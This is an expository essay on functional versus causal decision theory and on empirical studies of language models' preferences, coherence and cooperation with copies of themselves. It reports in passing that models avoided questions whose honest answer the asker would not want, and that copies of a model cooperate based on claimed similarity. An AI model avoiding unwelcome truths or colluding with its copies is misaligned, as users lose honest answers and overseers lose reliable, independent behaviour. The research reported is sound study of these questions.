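Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, want a theory that recommends both taking one box and smoking. Earlier writers had argued that no consistent theory could recommend both, because in each problem the agent can take a sure $1,000 while something outside her control settles whether she gets the million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two problems differ even by causal standards. A causal theorist would gladly accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the prediction, but she would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, offered before the cancer develops, because it would not improve her chances of survival.

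They trace the difference to the predictor's model of the agent. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Likewise, an accurate model of the agent's reasoning will reach the same conclusion as she does. The lesion contains no such model. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* states the principle behind this family of theories as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." Functional decision theory therefore replaces P(s | a) in the formula with the probability that s would hold if the agent's decision function had the output a. A full box is more likely if the output is "one box", while the lesion is equally likely under either output.

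The theory also applies when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because defecting adds $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An agent who follows functional decision theory treats her conclusion as her twin's conclusion too, so both cooperate.

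Functional decision theory differs from both causal and evidential decision theory when the agent has already seen the result of the prediction. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. He is good at prediction, and he starts the program and sends her a letter demanding payment only if he expects her to pay. Once the letter arrives, causal and evidential theorists both pay. Under functional decision theory the victim refuses, because the blackmailer would send her such letters if her decision function output "pay" but almost never would if it output "refuse". If he wrongly threatens a refuser 0.09 per cent of the time, refusers lose $900 on average, while payers always lose $1,000. If he made this mistake more than 0.1 per cent of the time, functional decision theory would recommend paying.

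| Problem | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Functional theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one | Take one |
| Newcomb's problem when the agent can see that both boxes are full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Dilemma against a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Blackmail by a good predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

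The second and last rows show that an evidential theorist can also have reason to build an agent that disobeys her theory. Before any prediction is made, she would prefer an agent that leaves the $1,000 even when it can see both sums, because such an agent will usually find the million in the second box. But once she can see the million, her theory recommends taking both sums.

### Self-effacing theories

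Derek Parfit called such theories self-effacing in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A theory is self-effacing if it implies that people who accept it should make themselves believe some other theory instead. Parfit mainly discussed the theory that each of us has most reason to do what would be best for himself, and moral theories such as consequentialism, but his argument applies equally well to decision theory.

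One of his examples adapts an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber tells a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children if he refuses. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats now have no effect on him, so the robber gains nothing by making them or carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, and a theory can recommend it without implying that the man's irrational acts under its influence are rational.

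Parfit concluded that a theory can be self-effacing without being false, because the effects of believing something don't determine whether it is true. If a billionaire paid a fortune to everyone who sincerely believed that 7 is even, we would all have a reason to acquire that belief, even though it would still be false.

The comparison with arithmetic may make this look easier than it is. Nobody expects believing arithmetic to make them better off, but a theory of rational choice, unlike arithmetic, is about how agents should pursue what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from people we love, in case they come to believe the correct theory and do worse as a result. They find it hard to accept that such a theory could be correct.

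As a general test, however, "reject any self-effacing theory" would eliminate every theory. Suppose a mind reader rewards people for choosing the alphabetically first option, but only if they do so because they accept "alphabetical decision theory", and ruins everyone else. Any theory that ranks options by their consequences would then recommend adopting alphabetical decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory is safe from someone who punishes agents for using it. Their objection must therefore be that causal decision theory is self-effacing in the wrong circumstances, and they need to say which circumstances count.

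### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. In his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?", the philosopher David Lewis gave the causal theorist's reply. He argued that two-boxers never had a chance to get the million because it wasn't there when they chose, and that the predictor had arranged for irrational people to have better options.

The winnings of a hundred agents of each kind show what each side has in mind:

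| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | 99 get $1,000,000 | 1 gets nothing | $990,000 |
| 100 two-boxers | 1 gets $1,001,000 | 99 get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Within each column, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers have the higher average because nearly all of them are in the first column. Lewis replies that a choice should be compared with the alternatives open to that agent, which all lie in the same column, while his opponents compare the rows.

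Several philosophers have defended theories that start from the rows. Interest in these theories predates functional decision theory. They are now often called "success-first" because their defenders judge an account of rationality by how well its followers do. David Gauthier held that we should assess dispositions to choose by what their owners can expect to gain, and that acting on the best disposition is rational even when another act would be better on that occasion. Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan even after the reasons for a particular step have gone. Christopher Meacham proposed a "cohesive" theory, on which agents should do what they would earlier have bound themselves to do.

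All of these need a step from "this disposition is the best one to have" to "the act it produces is rational". The argument against act utilitarianism needed a similar step, which Bales rejected. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys several attempts to defend the step, including arguments that it is rational not to reconsider a settled plan, or to follow a beneficial way of deliberating when it calls for an act one would rather not perform. The first kind is easier to accept for busy people than for ideal agents. A household saves effort by not reopening a decision, but an ideal agent can reconsider without effort and will see the extra $1,000.

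Yudkowsky and Soares try to take the step by limiting which successes count. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair on this view because the predictor rewards any agent who predictably takes one box, whatever theory she follows and however she reaches her decision. The problem that rewards alphabetical decision theory is not fair. They say they know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does systematically worse than a rival.

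This is a reasonable way to exclude bribes for holding a theory, but it probably won't persuade a follower of Lewis. The contents of the box depend on a forecast of the agent's behaviour, and Lewis's follower denies that she can still affect the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't yet define fairness exactly. For example, someone might punish anyone who acts as a certain functional decision theorist would. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but that theorist is bound to lose, and it is not obvious how to construct the matching problem for her rivals.

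They have another argument, which doesn't depend on which agents end up richer. An agent in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow, and that Death has already predicted perfectly whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo. A causal theorist treats Death's location as independent of her choice. Whatever probability she gives to Death being in Damascus, one of the two cities appears to offer at least an even chance of survival. Suppose someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Tossing it to choose a city would give her a real 50 per cent chance of living, which she values at $1,000,000. By causal calculations the coin doesn't improve her chances, so she keeps her dollar, even though she believes she will certainly die without the coin. This is a more serious problem than ending up poorer, because she gives up a chance of survival that she believes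 she could have.

### What an engineer would build

Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks that whether followers of functional decision theory "win" depends on what we measure. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay lose a little and those who refuse lose a great deal. The refusers do better only if we also count the letters they never received.

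He agrees that counting those letters can make sense when we are asking which decision rule an engineer should give an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. The answer depends on the environment. Suppose each Newcomb predictor is worth $979,000 more to a one-boxing agent than to a two-boxing one, and each person who hates one-boxers costs such an agent $2,000,000. The engineer should then build a one-boxer only if the agent will meet more than about two predictors for every hater. MacAskill makes the same point about Yudkowsky and Soares's question of which theory we would want a daughter to follow. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, he would hope that she followed a different theory.

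Schwarz also notes that an engineer considers the effects of one agent's dispositions, while an agent following functional decision theory considers what would happen if the theory gave a different output wherever it is used. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, and he is miserable as a result. A causal decision theorist with the same father has no children and a better life.

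Yudkowsky and Soares could call this problem unfair because its outcome depends on what the father did. But the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma against a twin also depends on what the twin does, so they would have to explain why only dependence on the father makes a problem unfair.

Schwarz's most useful suggestion for a designer is to change what the agent wants and keep its decision theory the same. In his version of the twin dilemma, both prisoners serve one year if they stay silent and five if they confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose the agent cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own. Confessing then raises their total from two years to ten if the twin stays silent, and leaves it at ten if the twin confesses. Staying silent is never worse and may be better, so a causal decision theorist will do it. Similarly, someone proud enough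 to prefer ruin to submission will refuse blackmail without any new theory of choice. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist who cares about others. She would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

This suggestion weakens the case for functional decision theory as the only way to get cooperative agents. But the engineer has changed the agent's goals, and an agent that values defiance for its own sake may refuse a demand its owner would much prefer it to accept, such as one from a blackmailer who made no prediction. Under functional decision theory, the refusal would depend on whether refusing makes the threat less likely.

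Another objection is that nobody can yet say exactly what functional decision theory recommends. To evaluate an option that the agent won't choose, we have to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Proofs by contradiction also start from false suppositions, but they do so to derive an absurdity, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that method, if the function recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the main open problem is working out what would change if the function's output were different. MacAskill adds that whether two physical processes compute the same function can depend on how we interpret them. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every answer that ours would show without one. It may be computing the negative of the sum, or its makers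 may use the sign to mean "positive", and he thinks no further fact settles which.

These difficulties count against functional decision theory in its present form, but they do not affect the causal theorist's calculation about which machine to build before a prediction. That calculation required only that the design influence the forecast. So even if functional decision theory turned out to be incoherent, causal decision theory would still recommend building a machine that does not follow causal decision theory.

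### A bomb in the box

MacAskill's main objection is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor simulated you and left a note explaining that she expected you to take Right. If she had expected you to take Left, she would not have put the bomb there. She makes one error in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

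Causal and evidential theorists pay the $100. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, even though you will burn. If your decision function had the output "Left", it would have had that output in the simulation too, and the box would almost certainly have been empty. This recommendation violates a principle that MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy. The principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, is that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one that brings the most.

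Abram Demski, a researcher who defends this family of theories, replied that MacAskill had evaluated the choice from the wrong point. In Demski's view, the theory that shows most clearly what is at stake is updateless decision theory, which assesses a whole policy by the probabilities the agent had before she learned anything about her situation. The policies in Bomb compare as follows:

| Policy on finding the note and the bomb | Expected result before the prediction |
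|---|---|
| Take Right | Almost certain to lose $100 |
| Take Left | Lose nothing, except for a chance of 1 in 10²⁴ of burning to death |

The second policy is better for anyone who thinks that burning to death is less than 10²⁴ times as bad as losing $100. Most of us accept a much greater risk of death when we cross the road to save money. Demski also holds that a decision problem should include a definite account of how agents get into it. That account supplies the earlier probabilities, and we can judge an agent by how well she does across everything that might have happened.

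MacAskill had seen an early form of this reply and tried to show that it proves too much. Suppose I used to think I preferred avocado to hummus, but I have now tried both and prefer hummus. He argued that, judged by my earlier beliefs, I should order avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers convincingly that even by my earlier beliefs, the policy of ordering whichever I turn out to like is better than ordering avocado regardless. Usually the best policy is to respond to new information in the ordinary way. Bomb is exceptional because someone's forecast of how you would respond to the information affects which information you receive.

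Another reply to MacAskill pointed out that his case doesn't specify whether the simulated version of you saw a bomb. If it saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken Left, and a real bomb can only mean that the predictor made her one mistake. Even an updateless agent would then take Right, because taking Right when there is a bomb doesn't change what the simulation does when there isn't. The objection works only if the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb.

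With that corrected, the two sides agree on more than their wording suggests. If a designer could program you before the prediction, and cared about $100 as much as assumed in the table, both would tell her to program "Left". They also agree that taking Left after seeing the bomb is fatal and taking Right is not. They disagree about whether the programmed choice is rational at the moment you make it.

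Causal decision theory never recommends an option that the agent knows will make things worse, but it may recommend that she stop using it. An agent who follows functional decision theory can keep it in every problem that its supporters count as fair, but she may have to walk into a fire that she can see. Parfit's argument gives us some reason to think that causal theory's failure is less serious, because a theory that recommends its own replacement can still explain, in its own terms, what the replacement achieves. The causal theorist gains money because she changed, whereas the agent who burns in Bomb can say in her defense only that the fire would probably not have been there.

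Supporters of functional decision theory will say, correctly, that this comparison covers only the unlucky survivor of a very good policy, but the survivor is the one who has to choose. Causal theorists never denied that her policy was good. Calling it good doesn't by itself give her a reason to carry it out.

### Evaluating agents and acts separately

MacAskill himself proposes applying expected utility to everything we might want to assess, including acts, characters and rules. Under causal decision theory, taking one box is then irrational, but being a one-boxer is rational if the agent can become one before the prediction. Like Thorstad on the hotel booking, MacAskill denies that any one thing is both rational and irrational. But here the judgments of the act and the character differ even for an agent that thinks instantly.

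The proposal handles most of the examples, but it has trouble with problems that nobody anticipated. Suppose a predictor looks up a remote digit of π. If the digit is odd, it asks you for $100. If the digit is even, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd. Before you know anything about the digit, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But suppose you first hear of the scheme when the predictor tells you that the digit is odd and asks for the money. A disposition to pay can no longer benefit you, and the digit could never have been even. If you apply causal decision theory to dispositions at this point, you will not adopt a disposition to pay.

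Elias Schmied raises an objection of this kind in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026). LessWrong is the online forum where much of this work appeared. Schmied thinks MacAskill's proposal also misses the unity of the idea, since every example involves acting as one would have committed oneself to act. A defender could answer that an agent who hears of the scheme too late has been unlucky, and that she doesn't regret failing to commit herself to something she had never imagined.

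### A theory of commitment

Schmied suggests that the two camps should stop arguing about which choices are rational. Both camps agree that if you could bind yourself in advance never to pay a blackmailer who is good at predicting your choices, you should. He proposes making one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory can continue to study rational choice, while "commitment theory" studies what this commitment covers.

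He illustrates it with a case from Parfit. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 when you arrive. Paying does you no good once you have arrived, so a causal theorist who cares only about herself would keep the money. The driver can tell that she would, so she is likely to die in the desert. Someone who has made the general commitment pays, without having to believe that paying is rational or that she is changing the past. In Bomb, she takes Left if she puts a low enough value on a tiny risk of death, although Schmied grants that whether a real person could do this is an empirical question.

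His claim that the commitment is "tautologically" beneficial seems too strong. Even if it is a tautology that good commitments are good to have, a vague promise to honour all of them may not be a good one to make today, since the person making it could misjudge what it covers and bind herself to something harmful. One reader replied that he would pay a few hundred dollars because his past self would have wanted him to, but would not burn to death for the same reason. If he is right about himself, he cannot make the commitment in full, and a good predictor will know it.

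Some of the people whose views Schmied was trying to reconcile replied to him, including Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who has written papers on functional decision theory. Easwaran told him that causal and functional decision theory are both right, the first about which act is rational and the second about which decision algorithm is. Newcomb's problem, he said, shows that the best algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act, contrary to what we naively expect. He compared this with the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism. Schmied disagreed, because supporters of functional decision theory claim that the act the algorithm produces is itself correct, and he thinks they are right.

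Yudkowsky rejected both readings. He said that a causal theorist who makes a grand commitment becomes a follower of Son-of-CDT and will lose to anyone who committed earlier. He also said that an agent following functional decision theory works out what her fixed algorithm outputs, rather than comparing algorithms as if she could swap one for another. Schmied answered that the first point hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has yet studied any of us closely enough to predict how we would have chosen before making such a commitment. That may be true of people, but it is less reassuring about a computer program, because others may have copied and tested its earlier versions.

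Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, objected that Schmied was giving up too much. He would rather look for an account on which agents should always do what is rational than agree that we should force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied has some sympathy with this. He offered commitment theory to start the conversation, and in *Decision theory and metaphysics* he argues that the full view needs claims about what is real, and defends them. For instance, someone who takes Left in Bomb has to believe that the many situations in which she would have found an empty box matter to her choice, although she can see that she is not in one of them.

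## How current AI systems choose, compared with the ideal

Nobody picked a decision theory for today's language models, although the dispute between causal and functional decision theory treats an agent's theory as something a designer picks. Developers train a large neural network to predict text, then adjust it by rewarding the outputs that people or automatic tests rate highly. This produces a learned policy, which turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). No programmer gave it a table of states or a formula for multiplying probabilities by utilities. We can still use expected utility theory to evaluate what the system does, just as we can for the householder who copies her choices from her grandmother's list.

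### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They put each question in both orders and fitted a statistical model in which the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model chooses x over y is then

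P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The fit is good if utilities estimated from some of the choices predict the others.

Larger models fitted better and came closer to satisfying transitivity. The researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

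Utilities can be assigned to any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of outcomes, so lotteries provide a more demanding test. Mazeika and colleagues offered the models gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility fitted to each gamble with the expected utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller for larger models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

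A single utility function can obscure which requirement of rationality a model fails. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, instead scored 14 models separately on many small elements of economic rationality and combined the scores into a report card. Those models are now old, but with this approach a high score on one element can't hide a low score on another.

### Making models do what they choose

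The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested mostly chose between imaginary outcomes, so their answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then perform them. The paper uses "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether a model wants anything.

In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as sorting 10 words or 20. They chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, like alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. In another, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer. Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models, so Mazeika and colleagues' result also holds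 for some choices with consequences.

However, several models had a large bias towards the option in a particular position. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias and removed it before ranking the tasks. This is reasonable for finding out which tasks a model favours, but the bias is itself a departure from the ideal, because an agent with coherent preferences would not change its choice when the options were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which has a similar effect, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes.

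### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when an option gets better. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, the versions might range from a town making a token effort to clean up its river to the town restoring it completely. Models compared all seven versions with each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that chooses the partly restored river over some other outcome should not then choose that outcome over the fully restored river.

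Across 100 ladders and 16 model configurations, the models preserved the order completely in only 59.5 per cent of cases on average, although they picked the stronger version 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared two directly. A version's position on the ladder also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. A utility function can therefore predict a model's choices well even though many of those choices contradict one another.

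The test is strict, because a single dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 1 in 12 chance of going wrong, only 59 per cent of ladders would pass. But the failures are probably not just random noise, because the researchers used the setting that makes a model give its most likely answer, and failures were concentrated in certain subjects, such as religion and personal freedom.

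In another respect the test is too easy, because a model passes if it gives the same answer at every step, whether it does so because the other outcome matters far more or because it ignores the improvements. The table compares the percentage of cases in which the choices never moved the wrong way with the percentage in which they showed a statistically reliable trend.

| Model | Never moved the wrong way | Reliable trend |
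|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning off | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning on | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning off | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 58.6% | 66.3% |

Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score for order and the lowest for trend, so some of its apparent coherence may come from answers that hardly changed. The model had also helped write the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that time to reason improves coherence more than size does. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the score for order at every size, and the Mini version beat the full-sized one. But reasoning weakened the trend in that family, and it lowered both scores for GLM-4.5. These results seem to be stronger evidence against a simple link between size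 and coherence than for reasoning as the remedy.

Models also depart from expected utility in some of the ways people do. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that their choices under risk fit prospect theory, and that the effect of wording depends on the topic. Scenarios about sport and military activity gave very different results from those about economics and careers. If models had only memorised the published experiments on prospect theory, the results would probably vary less between topics.

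### What a good fit shows about the inside

Neither the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage nor a fitted utility function implies anything about how an agent arrives at its choices. A network could produce a consistent ranking by weighing outcomes, by repeating opinions common in its training data, or by something in between.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by training simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves. The network therefore contains information about how it will rank outcomes. But a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so this result does not establish that the network uses a utility to choose.

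If the utilities guided behaviour more widely, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models judged each pair of pieces without seeing the prize.

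| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the piece from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort or not | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or merely "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds something harmful or no prize | 40.5% |

The result for the models' own rankings is indistinguishable from chance, and the second row shows that they could have written better. A utility maximiser that lost no utility by making an effort would have done its best for any prize it valued, so urging it on would have made no difference. If effort did reduce its utility, it would have tried harder for prizes it ranked higher. The models did neither. They may have treated the sponsor as fictional, although they did write worse when the prize would fund something harmful. Training against harmful requests could explain that result without the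 fitted utilities.

A utility function fitted to a model's forced choices predicts similar forced choices. A developer who wants to know what the model will do when it writes a report or controls a bank account has to test that separately.

### Playing against a similar model

Copies of the same language model often deal with one another, so they face something like the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models that it was playing the dilemma once against another agent, and how similar the two agents were on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers sampled each decision ten times.

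When the prompt did not mention similarity, every recent model defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, chose more or less at random. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, switching to full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 but never at the highest scores.

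A causal decision theorist defects whatever the score. An evidential decision theorist's choice depends on the score and how she interprets it. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other player makes the same choice as her with probability b and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating is worth 3b and defecting is worth b + 5(1 − b), so she should cooperate when b is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the other player instead defects whenever it does not copy her, cooperating is still worth 3b but defecting is always worth 1, so she should cooperate when b is above 1/3. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, the second more often.

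Another language model classified the reasons the models gave in their written reasoning. Appeals to the player's own payoff were common throughout, while appeals to the total welfare of both players were mostly absent, so the cooperation does not seem to come mainly from kindness. Arguments that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion became more frequent as the score rose. This is reasonable evidence about how the models justify their choices, but written reasoning does not always show what produced an answer.

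Some of the cooperation was unjustified under any decision theory. Three models cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. Several models cooperated less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference. Evidential decision theory can justify cooperating because of evidence about the other player, but rewording the same information adds no such evidence.

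### Being able to apply a theory and favouring it

These results show why a test has to separate competence in applying decision theories from preference among them. Causal decision theory's recommendation in Newcomb's problem is settled, but there is no agreed answer to how many boxes to take. A model could explain every theory perfectly and favour any of them. It could also take one box because many people online recommend it, yet be unable to apply evidential decision theory to a new case.

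Kundu and colleagues quote an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 by its developer, Anthropic, which found that more capable models had attitudes "more favorable to EDT". They credit Oesterheld and co-workers with establishing this trend in 2025. More capable models also differ from weaker ones in their training, which may have included different texts on decision theory and rewarded different styles of argument, so the trend does not by itself show that better reasoners converge on the better theory.

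Attitudes are also hard to measure cleanly. A reader's comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about that model's safety documentation, discusses a question in which Alice asks an AI assistant to check a machine learning program. The assistant notices that the program will train an agent to follow causal rather than evidential decision theory, and the question is whether it must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as favouring causal theory. As the commenter points out, the answer depends on other things too. A committed evidential theorist might also say no, perhaps because she thinks Alice asked only about bugs.

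### What rewards teach a learner in Newcomb's problem

Training by reward could push an agent towards one decision theory without anyone intending it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the usual theory of such learners, rewards depend only on the situation and the action. In this paper, they also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. For example, a self-driving car might do well in an experiment by driving cautiously. Once other drivers learn that such cars are always cautious, they may start cutting in front of the cars.

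In the researchers' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes only the opaque box, and it fills that box with probability p. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward for one box | Average reward for both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
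| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes brings 5 more than taking one. A learner that begins in the second row learns this and takes both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, so both estimates fall, but the gap between them remains. The learner ends up in the last row with an average reward of 5, although another policy would have earned 10.

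Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the actions that look best, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that no other action would bring a higher expected reward while the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent following that policy would expect more from taking both.

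Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, where the agent dies if Death correctly predicts which city it will choose, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A common type of learner almost always takes the action that looks best, with occasional random experiments, so it can never settle on an even mixture. Another type chooses at random but favors actions that look better. In experiments on a variant of the problem, it reliably found the right mixture if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But there is a different problem in which this type also provably fails to settle.

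The outcome is different if the predictor forecasts each act separately. With the original 99 per cent accuracy, a learner that tries both actions many times will learn to take one box, because doing so pays far more on average. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) had already reported that basic learners reach the solution with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. The same learning rule can produce a one-boxer or a two-boxer, depending on whether the predictor responds to the individual act or to the general policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues think a predictor that responds to the policy is more realistic for AI, because someone with the source code may know an agent's probabilities without knowing how a particular random choice will come out.

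Their theorems cover learners that assign values to actions. A learner that assigns values to whole policies would compare the entries in the last column of the table and take one box. The analysis also does not extend to policy gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, so it cannot explain why GPT-5.4 mini defects against its double while most of the other models cooperate.

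### Learning when to stop reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Longer chains often improve answers to hard problems, but every token takes time and computing power. Some systems, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, let the user limit the number of reasoning tokens. Developers can also train a model to adjust the length of its reasoning to the question.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, did this with a reward based on the value of computation, the expected improvement in a choice less the cost of the thinking. For a question x with correct answer y, a chain of reasoning z earns

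log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ · (number of tokens in z)

where P is the model's own probability of giving that answer and γ sets the price of a token. If the model would already give the right answer with probability 0.95, even a perfect chain can gain only 0.05, so a long one is not worthwhile. If the probability is 0.05, a perfect chain gains 3.0. The researchers had the model write four chains for each training question and scored them. They kept those that scored above the average for that question, trained the model on these, and repeated the process five times.

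The reward differs in one respect from Russell and Wefald's theory, in which a calculation that cannot change the agent's choice has no value. A chain that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.9 earns a reward, even though a model that always gives its most likely answer would have been right without it.

The comparison method, STaR, trains a model on reasoning chains of any length that led to correct answers. Both methods started from the same two small Meta models and used questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic.

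| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted with examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

Compared with STaR, the new reward cut token use by 23 per cent on the smaller model and 32 per cent on the larger one. These reductions are too large to be due to chance, but the small gains in accuracy could be.

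Reducing tokens by reasoning less about every question would not be good metareasoning, so De Sabbata and colleagues separated easy questions, which a model could answer without reasoning, from hard ones, which it couldn't. With the new reward, the smaller model used 72 tokens on easy questions and 145 on hard ones, a difference of 50 per cent, compared with 34 per cent under STaR. For the larger model the difference was 36 per cent under both methods, so the new reward shortened its reasoning without making it more sensitive to difficulty. Meta's instruction-trained versions of the models hardly adjusted to difficulty, with the 3B version using 221 tokens on easy questions and 222 on hard ones.

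On a set of questions unlike those in training, the savings over STaR were 36 per cent for the smaller model and 28 per cent for the larger. The larger model's accuracy fell from 40.2 to 36.4 per cent, which may be a real loss.

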